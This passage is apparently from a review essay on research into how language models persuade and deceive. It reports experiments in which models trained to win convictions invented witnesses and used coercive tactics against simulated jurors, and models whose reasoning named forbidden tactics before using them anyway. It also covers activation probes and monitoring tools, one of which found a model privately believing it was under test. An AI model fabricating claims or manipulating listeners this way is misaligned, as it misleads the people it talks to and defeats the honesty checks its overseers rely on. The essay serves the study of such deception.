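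Fabrication was most common when the juror was hard to convince. After training against the sceptical juror, the smaller model invented something in nearly every trial, compared with 73% of trials for a juror who started at 50%. Across 8,800 simulated trials, both logical arguments and false information were associated with larger increases in the juror's probability. The reward didn't depend on which of the two the model used, so training could favour whichever was easier to learn.

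The rise in fabrication is far too large to be noise, but the same Qwen model played the juror and checked the arguments, so a weakness in that model could affect both. A real juror would also hear from the defence, which might point out that a witness did not exist.

### Deceiving or mistaken

A false claim is an error rather than deception if the model has no indication that it is false. Researchers can look for deception by asking the model about the same fact in a neutral setting and comparing the answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty in this way, first establishing what a model appears to believe and then pressuring it to say something else. The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), including requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. Ren and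 colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

The table applies the comparison to the rucksack.

| Neutral answer | Sales pitch | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps out light rain only | It is waterproof | Deception, because the model can give the correct answer |
| It is waterproof | It is waterproof | A mistake |
| A different answer each time | It is waterproof | A claim made without any settled estimate of whether it is true |
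| It keeps out light rain, but the zips leak in heavy rain | It keeps out light rain | Possibly selective truth, which the comparison misses because the two answers don't conflict |

Wei and colleagues collected claims that the models had invented at the start, middle and end of training, and asked the model at each stage whether the claims were true. In one example, about an 1804 murder case that followed a ghost scare in Hammersmith, they asked whether it was a fact that nobody reported seeing a phantom that night. In one version of the test, the model saw only the case and the evidence. Another version put the model back in the middle of its prosecution, where the judge interrupted to demand a truthful answer.

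As training went on, the models became worse at recognising the fabrications, even though the fabrications became easier to recognise. The models also made more errors when they returned to the prosecutor's role. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrications were deception and others hallucinations. These results differ from those in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, where training changed the model's claims much more than its multiple-choice answers.

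The test cannot fully distinguish error from dishonesty. A model trained to say whatever gets a conviction may also tell the judge that an invented claim is true, since that helps the prosecution. Asking the model outside the trial reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the training has changed the model itself.

A further experiment by Wei and colleagues makes ignorance a less convincing explanation. Models given extra training in spotting fabrications became almost perfect at it, but still used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics per trial as models without this training. This falls short of proof, because a model that can recognise a falsehood when asked may not check for one while writing. In other runs, the model's written reasoning identified the tactics it had to avoid, but its argument then used them anyway, which is closer to knowingly breaking a rule.

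### Reading a persuader's internal activity

A model's neutral answer is also output, so researchers have tried to measure persuasion more directly by training probes on the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana trained probes on roughly 100 artificial conversations per category to detect the persuader's type of appeal, the listener's personality and whether persuasion succeeded.

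In a real conversation about donating to charity, a probe's estimate of the chance of success dropped sharply when the listener refused, but rose again when the conversation ended with "Have a nice day!" This suggests that the probe does not reliably distinguish politeness from agreement. Probes matched or beat some methods that prompt a language model to classify the conversation, and they ran much faster.

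However, these probes couldn't have detected a deceptive persuader. The researchers took the activations from a small Llama model that read the conversations afterwards. GPT-4o had written the training conversations, and humans had held the charity ones. The probes could therefore show how Llama interpreted a conversation, but not why the persuader had made a claim. A test for deception would need activations from the persuading model itself, recorded both while it makes a false claim and while it answers a neutral question about the same fact.

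A newer method translates a model's activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have carried much of the activation's information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where Claude seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so.

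In the watch case, such a tool might show whether the model represented the material as unknown when it wrote "silicone", which would be much better evidence of deception than the false pitch. But the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require faithful descriptions, so researchers need to check the descriptions by other methods, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did.

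*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) described how Anthropic's team had moved from trying to understand models completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move by December 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text as the basis for monitoring models in use, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

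Such tools are becoming more necessary because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Wei and colleagues could see from their models' written reasoning that the models knew the rules. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so a similar model trained to sell might leave no such evidence.

### Rewarding persuasion and honesty together

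The obvious remedy is to include honesty in the score. Wei and colleagues listed 11 dishonest or coercive tactics and subtracted 0.3 from the prosecutor model's reward for each one it used. The model still gains from inventing a witness if doing so raises the juror's probability by more than 0.3.

The penalty cut the number of these tactics by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. Adding initial training on clean arguments by GPT-5.4-mini raised the reductions to 72% and 61%. Without the penalty, the benefit of these clean examples faded as training for convictions continued. The two safeguards together also limited how much persuasiveness the models gained. With both in place, the smaller model became 31% more persuasive during training and the larger one 49%. Rewarding convictions alone had made the smaller model about 76% more persuasive and more than doubled the larger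 one's effect.

Most of the improvement came from fewer coercive tactics, such as telling the juror what probability to report. False and distorted claims were harder to remove. This may be partly because the model was penalized only once per trial for using false information, however many claims it invented. Wei and colleagues also class time pressure and appeals to guilt and fear as acceptable, so a model trained with this penalty could replace lies with guilt trips without being penalized. Akbulut and colleagues count similar appeals as manipulative.

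In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured deception by how much further from the truth a listener's beliefs moved. If a house has no garage and the seller's description takes a buyer from 50% to 90% sure that it has one, the buyer's belief has moved 0.4 further from the truth. This measure can detect a misleading impression even when every sentence is true. Across 60 conversations, its correlation with people's ratings of deceptiveness was 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the other measures tested.

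The researchers then trained Llama models to persuade a simulated buyer to visit a house. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and a higher belief score means the buyer was misled more.

| Model or training | Success at the task | False belief |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama chatbot | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reward for avoiding false beliefs | 0.40 | 0.11 |
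| Reward for success and for avoiding false beliefs | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The strictest training reduced false beliefs by 77.6%. Abdulhai and colleagues say this did not significantly sacrifice performance, but success at the task fell by about a quarter. Imitation seems the better trade-off here, since it halved false beliefs with almost no loss of task success. The two reward-based versions used different training algorithms, so their scores don't show whether adding a reward for success made the model less honest. Asking a model to be honest was unreliable. A larger Llama told to be truthful still scored 0.75 for false belief.

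Another approach is to train models to choose which information to reveal. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a small Llama model this way, and it became about as persuasive to simulated listeners as much larger models. They describe the approach as influence without deception and base it on a theory in which the listener knows how the persuader selects information.

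Suppose a dealer has 100 used cars, of which 30 are sound, and buyers want at least a 50% chance of getting a sound one. If the dealer reveals each car's condition, 30 cars sell. The dealer can instead use a lenient inspection that passes all 30 sound cars and 30 of the faulty ones. Buyers who know how the inspection works will still buy any of the 60 cars that pass, because half of them are sound, so the dealer doubles sales without deceiving anyone.

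A customer talking with a sales chatbot usually doesn't know how it selects information. If the chatbot says truthfully that a car passed inspection, a customer who assumes the inspection is strict will be nearly certain the car is sound, even if half the cars that pass are not. Penalizing false claims would not discourage the chatbot from misleading customers this way, since the car did pass, but scoring it on what the customer believes could.

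## What the surveys of this research cover and leave out

Experiments on persuasion by language models now appear faster than most people can read them, so regulators, campaigners and journalists are likely to rely on surveys, which collect and sort other researchers' studies. Survey writers choose which studies to include and what to record about each one. Depending on these choices, readers may learn that models change minds without learning whether the models do so honestly.

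Noels and colleagues released their survey in November 2024 and later revised it to cover studies up to October 2025. They sort experiments under the five headings below. These come from the first version, which also included a sixth factor, appeals to authority, that the revision dropped.

| What they record | Main categories |
|---|---|
| Field | Politics, public health, marketing and e-commerce, charity, misinformation |
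| Factor that may affect persuasion | Dialogue, model size, labels naming an AI as the author, instructions, personalisation |
| Study design | Random assignment, separate groups, a human comparison, measurement before and after, later follow-up |
| Measure of success | Changed opinions, agreement, intentions, engagement, perceived effectiveness |
| Verdict | Better than humans, on par, inferior, no comparison |

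Overall, they conclude that models persuade about as well as people and sometimes better. They wrote in the first version that models had "already achieved human-level or even super-human persuasiveness" in fields including politics, marketing and public health.

The evidence on some of the factors looks more mixed in the revision. The first version concluded that dialogue typically persuades better than static text, but the revision reports conflicting results. The first version also said that microtargeting seems to make political messages more persuasive, though it described the evidence as limited. One study it discussed there, by Hackenburg and Margetts, had found no such benefit.

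### What a search by relevance can miss

Noels and colleagues' searches returned 4,783 articles and 4,171 preprints, which are papers released before journal review. The researchers ranked the results by relevance and screened the top 200 articles and the top 50 preprints, or 2.8% of all records. They screened 1.2% of the preprints, although many of the newest results in this field first appear as preprints.

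Stopping early can be reasonable, because a broad search returns many irrelevant records and a good ranking puts most of the useful studies near the top. The best test is how many eligible studies were still turning up near the cut-off. If five of the last twenty articles screened had qualified, the next twenty would have been worth reading too. Even if only 1% of the 8,704 unscreened records were eligible, that would be 87 studies, nearly three times the 30 in the first version's table. The actual number of missing studies could be smaller, since some preprints are early versions of articles on the other list.

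Ranking by relevance also favours papers that use the searcher's vocabulary. The title of Meta's AdLlama study, for example, refers to ad text and reinforcement learning, not persuasion. Researchers may describe trials of vaccine chatbots as studies of uptake. Research on deception is especially easy to miss, because its titles tend to use words such as "honesty", "bullshit" (in one case) or "manipulation".

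Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, searched much more narrowly and checked everything they found. They searched five databases for titles that combined a term such as "AI" or "GPT" with "persuasion", "persuasive", "persuade" or "persuasiveness", and found 199 records, or 112 without duplicates. They rejected 63 based on the title and summary and another 42 after reading the full text, which left seven studies.

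Their method is easier to repeat, but it has the same problem with vocabulary. Lin and colleagues' election study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, came out after the search ended in May 2025. The search might have missed it anyway, because "persuading" was not one of the search terms.

### An empty column for models that do worse

The revised survey lists no studies in its column for models that persuade less well than humans. The first version listed one, by Teigen and colleagues, with a footnote explaining that they had used only AI-written messages. They had found that people rated arguments as less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. The study tested the effect of labels and didn't compare AI writing with human writing, so it did not belong in the column.

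The column is empty, but humans did score higher in at least one study. In the propaganda experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, 47.4% of people agreed with a claim after reading human propaganda, compared with 43.5% after reading GPT-3's. In the first version, Noels and colleagues called GPT-3's propaganda slightly less compelling but marked the study as on par. That label is defensible if the gap could be due to chance, but a reader who saw only the column would not know there was a gap.

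Reviewers can classify the same study in opposite ways. Noels and colleagues list an experiment by Lim and Schmälzle among those where AI did better than humans, because people preferred the AI's health messages when they didn't know who had written them. Hölbling and colleagues cite what appears to be the same experiment as one where models did no better than humans.

The column for better-than-human results also conflicted with other parts of the survey. Of the 30 studies in the first version's table, Noels and colleagues marked ten as better than human, eleven as on par and one as inferior. Seven had no comparison with humans, and one had no verdict. The same table records no human control group for four of the ten studies marked as better than human. One of those four was Hackenburg and Margetts' study, which the survey's text lists as on par.

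The ten studies also measured different things. Shin and Kim found that customer complaints edited by a model seemed more likely to win compensation than unedited ones, which shows that a person with a model can be more persuasive than a person without one. Zhou and colleagues found that AI-written misinformation was harder to detect, but that does not necessarily make it more convincing. The ten also include Karinshak and colleagues' vaccine experiment, although it used only GPT-3's best messages.

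A single verdict per study can't show such differences. Surveys would be more informative if they recorded what the human and the model each had to do, how much their results differed, and the margin of error.

### An average of twelve results

A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of several studies into one estimate. Hölbling and colleagues combined twelve comparisons between models and humans, covering 17,422 people. They first converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

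$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{model}} - \bar{x}_{\text{human}}}{s}$$

The two averages are the average outcomes for people persuaded by a model and by a human, *s* is the standard deviation, and *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects a bias in small studies. A positive *g* means the model did better.

They then took a weighted average of the twelve values:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, g_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}$$

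Here *v_i* is the uncertainty of each result, which is smaller in larger studies, and τ² is how much the true effect varies between studies. If the true effect varies a lot, even a huge study measures it only in that study's own circumstances, so the formula gives the study less extra weight.

The average difference between models and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favor, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09. On the scale of support for the tram, where answers had a standard deviation of 25, the model would be half a point ahead of a human, with a range from about 1 point behind to 2 points ahead. This compares models with human persuaders rather than with no message, so it doesn't show that models fail to persuade.

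Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation between results reflects real differences and the rest is chance. If a model beats humans by 0.30 in one study and loses by 0.26 in another, the average of 0.02 describes neither study. They therefore looked for features that might explain the variation, testing each one alone and then all of them together in one statistical model.

| Comparison | Difference in *g*, tested alone | Difference in *g*, combined model |
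|---|---|---|
| Single message instead of dialogue | −0.05 | −0.49 |
| GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 | −0.06 | +0.22 |
| Claude 3 instead of GPT-4 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Politics instead of health | −0.04 | −0.22 |

None of these differences was statistically significant when tested alone, but all four were in the combined model, which accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. Hölbling and colleagues warn that this may be overfitting, where a model has so many adjustable numbers that it can match the data by chance.

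The list of studies suggests that this warning deserves more emphasis than the 82%. The twelve results cover only seven combinations of language model, format and subject, and the combined model fits six parameters to them. No two results differ only in whether people had a dialogue. The GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 results all came from single messages, the Claude results all came from dialogue, and the GPT-4 results came from dialogue for politics and single messages for health. The apparent tenfold increase in the benefit of dialogue therefore depends on assumptions about how the effects of language model and subject add up.

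GPT-3's advantage over GPT-4, the strangest figure in the table, may have more to do with how the messages were selected and the type of text than with the models. The only direct comparison of these models in the same format and on the same subject is between single messages about health. Karinshak and colleagues had hand-picked the GPT-3 messages, while the GPT-4 messages were stories used to test how well AI could persuade through narrative.

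There was also some sign that small studies had given unusual results, which can happen when researchers publish only their successes. A standard test for this pattern was significant (p = 0.018), but a second method found no sign of missing studies. The model had an unusually large advantage in one small study, the version of the GPT-4 debate experiment in which it knew personal details about its opponent. Hölbling and colleagues think those details probably explain the result, but Salvi and colleagues' later correction weakens that explanation.

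The average is also out of date as a guide to current models. The newest model in the meta-analysis was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most of the human persuaders had no special expertise. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that much newer models were more persuasive than elite debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations.

### Where deception drops out

The revised survey by Noels and colleagues includes only studies that involved an intention to persuade and measured an outcome in people. It excludes studies that analysed only text. These rules are sensible for a survey of how well models persuade, because a text can use many persuasive tactics without changing anyone's mind.

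The same rules exclude much of the best evidence about why models mislead. They leave out the simulated shop, courtroom and flight bookings studied by Liang, Wei, Wu and their colleagues because these involved no real customers or jurors. Requiring an intention to persuade also excludes cases where a chatbot misleads a voter about a registration deadline by mistake.

The survey's table of qualifying studies has no column for whether the model's claims were true or for the tactics it used. A study of a tram chatbot that cites real traffic figures could therefore have the same row as a study of one that invents them. The closest the survey came to listing a tactic was appeals to authority, a factor that the revision dropped.

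Noels and colleagues discuss deception, including persuasion with fabricated statistics, GPT-3's propaganda and the quiz in which models steered people towards wrong answers. The first version of their paper also described work by Metzger and colleagues, who found that an authoritative style raised trust more than disclaimers about a model's abilities did. This suggests that a confident chatbot might mislead people even when its answers come with a warning.

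The surveys' misinformation category is harder to use because it combines studies of chatbots that correct false beliefs with studies of false messages written by models. In one study of the first kind, by Costello and colleagues, belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 20%. Readers can't tell from the number of studies in the category how many tested deception.

Noels and colleagues name the spread of misinformation, amplified bias and invasion of privacy as the main ethical risks, and call for new guidelines and regulation. These risks are real, but the survey's table doesn't record accuracy, so readers can't tell from it how common misinformation is in persuasive conversations. *Computational persuasion technologies, explainability, and ethical-legal implications* (Calvaresi, Carli and colleagues, 2025) reviews the ethical and legal questions for persuasive technology more generally.

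The meta-analysis loses evidence of deception in another way. Hölbling and colleagues needed one number from each experiment. For the quiz, they used the rate at which people went along with the persuader, which doesn't distinguish people led to a right answer from people led to a wrong one. The calculation therefore leaves out the fall in accuracy, which was the evidence of false beliefs.

Hölbling and colleagues point out that researchers almost always measure outcomes and rarely the psychological process behind them. They want to know, for example, whether dialogue works because people think harder about the arguments or because they find the source more credible. Such measurements would help researchers identify manipulation, which depends on whether someone could weigh the reasons. But a person can think hard about an invented statistic, so researchers would still need to check whether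 the claims are true.

### Reviews that include tactics and deception

*Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader survey, covering more than 150 papers. It treats AI as something that can persuade, be persuaded, or judge persuasion by others. The survey appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2026.

Bozdag and colleagues began with a small set of important papers, then looked at the works those papers cited and at later works that cited them. This method can find studies that a keyword search would miss because they use different words, but it can also miss recent or isolated work that nobody has cited yet. The team published a spreadsheet of the papers they had collected, including those they left out and the general reasons why, so others can check their choices.

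Their survey covers tactics in much more detail. It describes several lists, including one by Zeng and colleagues that divides 40 techniques into ethical and unethical ones. To discourage smoking, an ethical message might explain the risk of lung cancer, while an unethical one might claim that a single puff causes instant and irreversible brain damage. Other researchers have drawn up lists of eight, ten or 22 techniques, and Bozdag and colleagues conclude that the field has no agreed list. This makes it hard to compare how often models manipulate people across studies, since a guilt trip may count as manipulation in one study but not in another.

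Detecting persuasive tactics is also difficult. Bozdag and colleagues report that classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, do better with simple tactics in short passages than with complex ones. Researchers have trained and tested most of these classifiers on human writing. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) reports that openly persuasive AI texts can be easier to detect than human ones, but subtle AI persuasion consistently makes detection worse. Noels and colleagues leave out text-only studies of this kind, which bear directly on whether an outside auditor could catch a covert campaign. Bozdag and colleagues are most concerned about influence that builds up slowly over many conversations, which classifiers designed for single messages would have difficulty detecting.

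Using language models as judges doesn't solve this. Bozdag and colleagues describe one study in which models judged the persuasiveness of arguments about as well as people did, and another in which they ranked arguments with only about 55% accuracy. Durmus and Cardie also found that, in debates on religion and politics, readers' existing beliefs can predict an argument's success better than its wording does. Even a perfect analysis of the text would therefore leave much of the outcome unexplained.

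Bozdag and colleagues found that researchers had paid less attention to safeguards against harmful persuasion than to generating or evaluating it. Such persuasion risks are central to Jones and Bergen's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), which covers both persuasion and deception. Their journal version, *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics* (2026), discusses fraud, political misinformation, addictive AI companions and AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. It reviews experiments on how readily models deceive and how well they persuade, similar to Akbulut and colleagues' pairing of propensity and efficacy.

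Jones and Bergen's review is the most useful of these for a reader interested in deception. They also weigh proposed remedies, including training models to be truthful and monitoring their hidden states, the internal activity behind their output. But separate experiments on deceiving and persuading can't show whether deception was what persuaded people.

They also reach a rather cautious conclusion about persuasion by current standards, judging models to be roughly as persuasive as untrained human participants. This fits the average that Hölbling and colleagues calculated but not the results of later contests with experts.

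### What participants think they are talking to

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) object to how most of this research measures persuasion. They argue that randomised trials of short-term attitude change can't explain how a conversation persuades, because every conversation takes its own course and people bring different assumptions to it. They call for researchers to study participants' beliefs about what a chatbot knows, how it works and whose interests it serves.

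They illustrate this with conversations from Costello and colleagues' experiment, in which a chatbot called DebunkBot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants resisted because they found the chatbot gullible. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one wrote. Most research on treating machines as human has looked at how this increases trust, but here treating the chatbot as human gave people a reason to dismiss its argument. The quotations don't show how common such resistance was or how much it reduced persuasion.

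Asking people whose interests they think a chatbot serves would be particularly useful for detecting deception. If participants in the US election experiment had answered that question before and after their conversation, the researchers would know how many believed the chatbot was neutral while it argued for Harris or Trump. Researchers can ask this question within a randomised trial, so trials and interviews are compatible. Wardle and colleagues regard trials as essential but insufficient.

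They concentrate on using models to counter false beliefs and deliberately exclude research on disinformation written by models. The table compares the evidence the five reviews cover.

| Review | Outcome evidence | Text evidence | Model evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noels and colleagues | Main subject | Described for some studies but not recorded in the table | Outside the criteria unless people were also tested |
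| Hölbling and colleagues | Main subject, where models competed with humans | Brief remarks on style | None |
| Bozdag and colleagues | Ratings by people and automatic scores | Tactics and how to detect them | How models respond to persuasion |
| Jones and Bergen | How well models persuade | How readily models deceive | Monitoring hidden states as a safeguard |
| Wardle and colleagues | Criticism of short-term measures | What people wrote to one chatbot | None |

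Future reviewers could record deception while still requiring studies to measure an outcome in people. For each experiment, they could note whether anyone had checked the model's claims, whether participants knew which side it was on, and whether participants had answered any factual questions. Many entries would be blank, since most experiments on political persuasion measure only opinions, but researchers planning the next study could see what nobody had measured.
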